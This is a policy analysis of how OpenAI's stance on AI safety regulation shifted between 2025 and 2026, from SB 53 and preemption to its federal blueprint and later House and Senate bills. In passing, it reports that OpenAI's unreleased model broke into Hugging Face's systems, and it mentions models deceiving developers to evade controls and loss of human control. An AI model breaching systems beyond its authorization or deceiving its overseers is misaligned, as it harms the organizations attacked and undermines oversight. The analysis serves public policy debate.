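### Substitution and harmonization

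*The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay published on Substack in September 2025, objects that Lehane asked for substitution and called it harmonization. Governments harmonize their rules when they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but keep their own power to enforce. Under substitution, one government gives up that power because a company has satisfied another government. The essay accepts that California shouldn't run its own tests for classified biological threats, but argues that the state can require public safety protocols, collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers.

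Several of the essay's quotations do not match the letter OpenAI published. The essay quotes Lehane as asking California to recognize "compliance" with outside frameworks, but in the published letter he asked it to recognize a signature or an agreement. Signing or agreeing requires even less of a developer than complying, so the error doesn't weaken the objection.

The essay also argues that federal preemption is justified only if the federal standard protects people at least as well as the state laws it displaces. No such standard existed in 2025, and OpenAI had not proposed one. It had offered voluntary cooperation in its March submission, and it offered a similar voluntary agreement in the letter to Newsom.

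The case for harmonization is still good, as incident reporting shows. Suppose a model disrupts a power grid and injures people. Under the EU Code, its developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York's later law generally allows 72 hours. Staff who should be containing the incident would have to work out which definitions it meets and write several versions of the same report. If every government accepted the same report, staff would save time, and the public would lose nothing as long as each government received a copy.

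A similar argument applies to safety frameworks. CSIS found that all nine sets of rules it compared call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. California could reasonably accept a framework written for Brussels if it was public and covered the same model, and if the attorney general could still sue a developer that broke it. Lehane's letter included none of these conditions.

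### What California adopted

Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably before passing it, though not in the way Lehane had proposed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm.

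Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that matched or exceeded the law's protections, California should align with them to spare businesses duplicate requirements. He said the law already did this for incident reports through a "compliance pathway."

That pathway covers only incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California deems it compliant with the state's incident-reporting rules as long as it does so. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer.

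Lehane had asked California to treat signing the EU Code or entering a testing agreement with CAISI as satisfying all of the state's requirements. Under SB 53, federal standards can replace only one of those requirements, a state office chooses the standards, and the developer must meet them. The EU Code cannot qualify because it is not federal. A CAISI testing agreement does not appear to qualify either, because the standards must come from a law, regulation or guidance document.

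Another clause, near the end of SB 53, may come closer to what OpenAI wanted. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a CAISI agreement counts as a contract and forbids a developer from disclosing classified test results, the developer could probably leave those results out of its public report, but it would still have to meet the act's other requirements.

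New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar pathway, also limited to incident reports. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which also lets qualifying federal rules satisfy its requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The firm notes that in all three states, officials decide which federal rules qualify, and a developer that chooses a federal rule and then breaks it violates state law. Even Illinois therefore keeps the enforcement power that Lehane's proposal would have removed.

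### When OpenAI began to support SB 53

In 2026 OpenAI described itself as a supporter of SB 53. Its June 3 public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) backs state efforts to align around SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) credited California with establishing "the core disclosure framework". In August, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. OpenAI had lobbied against the legislation the year before, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

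Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 in 2025 differ. GovTech, which covers technology in government, named OpenAI and Meta among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents", while *Charting the Future of AI Governance*, by the law firm Mintz, stated that leading AI labs did not publicly oppose its passage. The Assembly committee's September summary named Anthropic as a supporter and several industry groups as opponents, but did not mention OpenAI. These accounts can be reconciled, because OpenAI could ask for an exemption from SB 53's requirements without opposing the bill by name.

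OpenAI did not support SB 53 while legislators were deciding whether to pass it, and it had still not endorsed the bill when Newsom signed it. Afterward, as Nolan reported, the company said it was "pleased" that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". OpenAI was welcoming the part of the law closest to its own request. It can truthfully say that it supports SB 53 now.

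In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, from May 2026, Lehane said OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, another of SB 53's co-sponsors, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken the law. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin in 2025 over his work on it. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. Lehane and Calvin agree that OpenAI influenced the law, and the text became more lenient over the summer, but industry groups were also asking for changes, so it is hard to say which concessions OpenAI won.

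### The December 2025 executive order

In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws", according to CSIS. The order did not repeal SB 53. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in its legislative recommendations, to preempt burdensome state AI laws.

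OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 and Lehane's July article both discuss state and federal AI law at length, but neither mentions the order. By then OpenAI was pursuing what Lehane calls reverse federalism, in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. It still wanted Congress to preempt state frontier safety laws once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, but was encouraging states to pass them in the meantime. Lehane told Politico that states such as California were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question had been "what kind" of regulation they would choose.

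## OpenAI's 2026 call for mandatory federal rules

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory federal safety duties for frontier developers, which its 2025 submissions had left out. The June 3 announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), described a national law built on the state laws of California, New York and Illinois, a stronger CAISI, and a government program to improve defenses against AI-enabled attacks. The White House had just issued an executive order on testing frontier models, but that testing was voluntary.

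The blueprint would require companies to evaluate whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They would also have to look for misalignment, loss of human control, and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Companies would have to apply safeguards and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. They would have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect unreleased models from theft, and report critical safety incidents, and they could not retaliate against whistleblowers. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year.

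Most of these duties come from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI called a foundation for federal law and "not its endpoint". The audits are a real concession because OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which included them, and California's legislators dropped them from SB 53.

OpenAI limited the incident-reporting duty to incidents "involving deployed models". When its unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face a month later, OpenAI could have argued that this wording did not require it to report the incident.

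### A test that a model does not have to pass

The most important new duty would be a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, starting once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. The evaluation would cover what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then decide whether to release the model.

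The blueprint includes the test that Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, but it sets no standard that a model must meet before release. If CAISI found that a new model gave a novice serious help in making a pathogen, and that users could get past its refusals with an hour's effort, the developer could publish that finding, explain why it disagrees, and release the model the same day.

OpenAI also wanted a deadline for CAISI's evaluations, after which developers could "deploy without penalty" if CAISI hadn't finished. For example, if the law allowed 60 days and four developers submitted models in the same month, but CAISI had the staff to evaluate only two, the other two could be released untested. OpenAI listed bandwidth, hardware, personnel "or other constraints" as possible causes of delay, and didn't exclude delays caused by a developer giving CAISI access late. Congress could fix that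 by starting the deadline period only when CAISI has everything it needs.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, commented on the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and concluded that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory". She objected mainly to the deadline, because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and proposed giving the agency a limited extension instead. A draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, and she expected even that to be tight, since CAISI would be competing with AI companies for staff. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would provide a fifth of that amount.

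Khan accepts that OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the blueprint reasonable because testing by a civilian agency, mostly outside classified settings, was less likely to turn into a licensing system. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Ball in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* and added that if the test results were alarming enough, the executive branch would act with or without specific authority, and the major labs would cooperate.

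That is plausible for a model that almost everyone finds frightening. It is less reassuring when CAISI's testers consider a model too risky and its developer disagrees, which is when a legal power to block deployment would matter. Not all of the industry shared OpenAI's refusal. Eight days after the blueprint, as Khan notes, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

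Without a power to block, the consequences a company faces afterward matter more. OpenAI wrote that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and should not provide "blanket safe harbors". This was a change from March 2025, when it asked for liability protections. But ruling out blanket safe harbors still allows narrow ones, and OpenAI did not say whether a company could use compliance with the federal rules as a defense in court. Khan also asks who could sue and what standard of care a court would apply.

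She also objects that accountability under the plan depends on severe harm, which isn't quite fair. OpenAI separately called for "enforceable consequences" when a company fails to meet its safety, reporting or transparency obligations, whether or not anyone is hurt. It did not specify the size of the penalty or which agency would impose it. Mowshowitz thought million-dollar fines, the most SB 53 allows, would be useless against companies this large, and doubted that even billion-dollar fines would be enough unless the government could also force a company to comply.

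### Giving up state law first

In return for the federal duties, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on matters such as protecting young people, electricity and AI education.

Congress can override SB 53 with one sentence, but the federal replacement would need tests and institutions that don't exist yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI never defined "severe risk", though its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. Khan compares "critical safety incident" with the reporting trigger in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. That trigger still had no settled definition four years later. Khan fears a period in which the state laws no longer apply and the federal rules aren't yet binding.

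OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress preempt the states "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". If "in place" means working, California could enforce SB 53 until CAISI was ready, which would avoid a gap in enforcement. The gap could last for years if the phrase only means enacted. Congress could prevent it by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had completed its first evaluations, and the blueprint doesn't rule this out.

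Khan also worries that, whatever the timetable, CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it was measuring and depend partly on their data. She argues that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, even if the statute is neutral. She also asks why the plan relies on private auditors, whom the developers would choose and pay, when there are only about five frontier labs and government staff could assess them directly. But the government would have to hire many of those staff from the labs, which would create another conflict of interest. Her suggestion that developers file complete transparency reports with a regulator is easier to adopt, and would address her concern that they would decide what to redact from the public versions.

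Mowshowitz was much more positive, and said the document exceeded his expectations "a lot". He could imagine accepting something like it as the minimum deal on AI safety in exchange for preemption. But he thought the state laws were already weak compromises that Congress would weaken further, and that the federal government might not enforce the resulting law, or might enforce it selectively. He also feared that politicians would consider the problem solved. If preemption covered all frontier risks and Congress never returned to the subject, the country would have given up a lot for some transparency. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was similarly wary of preemption.

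Under this bargain, states would lose their powers for as long as the law stood, even though the quality of federal enforcement would change with each administration. Better drafting could not fully fix this imbalance.

### From July to September

In his July 15 post on reverse federalism, Lehane said the states' matching laws should all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. New York had adopted California's disclosure rules, and Illinois had added outside verification. He warned against "policy creep" and, much as Kwon had in 2024, said states should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage significant national security risks.

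His list for the states omits whistleblower protections, though he wanted Congress to require them. He wrote that legislation often includes extra provisions to win votes, but did not say which ones he meant. A state that followed his list exactly would require audits, which SB 53 does not, but would leave out SB 53's whistleblower protections.

OpenAI's tone had changed by September, after the summer's training pause and the Critical designation for Astra. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on September 9 that the prospect of AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, limited to the handful of companies building the most capable systems. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The June blueprint had included measurement and advice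 on this subject, but no rule.

He also closed part of the gap in incident reporting, with a requirement that fits the Hugging Face case almost exactly. A developer would have to promptly notify another organization in writing if a model under development or evaluation got past that organization's security without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information.

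In July Lehane had worried about states doing too much, and now he wanted them to "raise the bar". He endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, which would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to register and to meet standards of independence and transparency.
- SB 1119, which would require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use.
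- AB 1864, which would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, follow federal screening standards.

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before. He wrote that it had changed its mind after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen", but he didn't say which bills. The explanation makes sense for AB 1864, since checking who is ordering dangerous DNA matters more as models become more capable. It would be a poor explanation for SB 1119, because a chatbot can harm a teenager even if it isn't one of the most capable models.

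All four bills had already passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom. OpenAI's support could still influence his decision, but it came too late to help the bills through committee, where opponents usually win concessions. Its support for SB 813 is still notable because OpenAI preferred federal rules for independent assessors but backed a state system because Congress had not acted.

### Partial support for the FRONTIER Act

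In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward".

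The frontier safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) listed three sponsors from each party. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and disclose incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license independent verification organizations to assess developers' models and safety measures. Reportable incidents could include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

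*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill would also have let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even one used only inside the company that made it. OpenAI had not proposed this power. The bill would have barred states from passing new laws on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting.

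On September 15 Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, namely the requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI had already asked for annual audits in the blueprint, so the new step was supporting them in a bill. Supporting the emergency orders would have been a larger concession, because they would let the commerce secretary overrule a developer, whereas the blueprint said developers should "remain responsible for deployment decisions".

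Two days after the roundtable, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### The bills of early December

By December the leading proposals had become much stricter. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by a discussion draft in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. OpenAI's June terms differ from all of them.

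| | Power to block a model | Who tests | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | None; the developer decides | CAISI before public release; certified private assessors periodically | Preempts laws on the same frontier risks |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Yes | Independent verification organizations | Does not preempt stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, and advanced models need approval before release | Independent verification organizations | Does not preempt stronger state laws |
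| SAFE AI Act | Yes, held by the commerce secretary | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Does not preempt stronger state laws |

OpenAI's position on testing is close to that of SAFE AI, the strictest of the three bills. Both call for government experts to examine a model before release, whereas the other two bills leave that work to private organizations. But SAFE AI's evaluators would also test a model before the company used it internally, and the model would have to meet government standards.

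The disagreement is in the other two columns. All three bills would let the government stop a dangerous model, and MONITOR would create a licensing system, which is roughly what Altman requested in 2023. None would override stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wanted to leave room for her state's own safeguards. In June, the main bipartisan House draft had included preemption. Lehane did not mention preemption in his September post, but he referred Congress to the blueprint, which includes it.

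SAFE AI also addresses fully autonomous self-improvement, the danger OpenAI had put at the center of its argument. OpenAI wrote in September that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, and SAFE AI would let a government agency decide when that is. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, or the resources used to build them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The act's weakness is that most of it would take 18 months to apply, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once.

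None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Only SAFE AI has sponsors from both parties, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Any bill this Congress does not pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

The executive branch has moved faster. Its June order said that nothing in the relevant section authorized "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's later actions amount to a licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize the current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

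This changes what OpenAI would achieve by opposing a government veto. In June, companies were supposed to decide on releases themselves if the government had no formal power to block them. If the administration can already delay a release informally, a statute with published standards and a right of appeal might give developers more protection than they have now.

### The company and its president's money

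Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future* the same week as the new bills. It called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence, Hashim and colleagues report. Brockman has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the three state laws that OpenAI wants Congress to build on.

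Brockman donated personally, and OpenAI can disagree with its president about an election. But legislators deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill may pay more attention to what happened to Bores than to a post on OpenAI's website. Mowshowitz said he would be content with the blueprint if it became OpenAI's real position, "including that of the PACs it supports", and if the underhanded tactics he complained of stopped.

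On the other hand, OpenAI says it supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside verification of a developer's disclosures, and it backed independent audits in a bill before the Massachusetts legislature. OpenAI would have to pay for these checks and could not drop them when they became inconvenient, though it had already decided it could accept them. In September Lehane promised to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". SAFE AI fits that description because it would give the government a veto and leave California free to go further.
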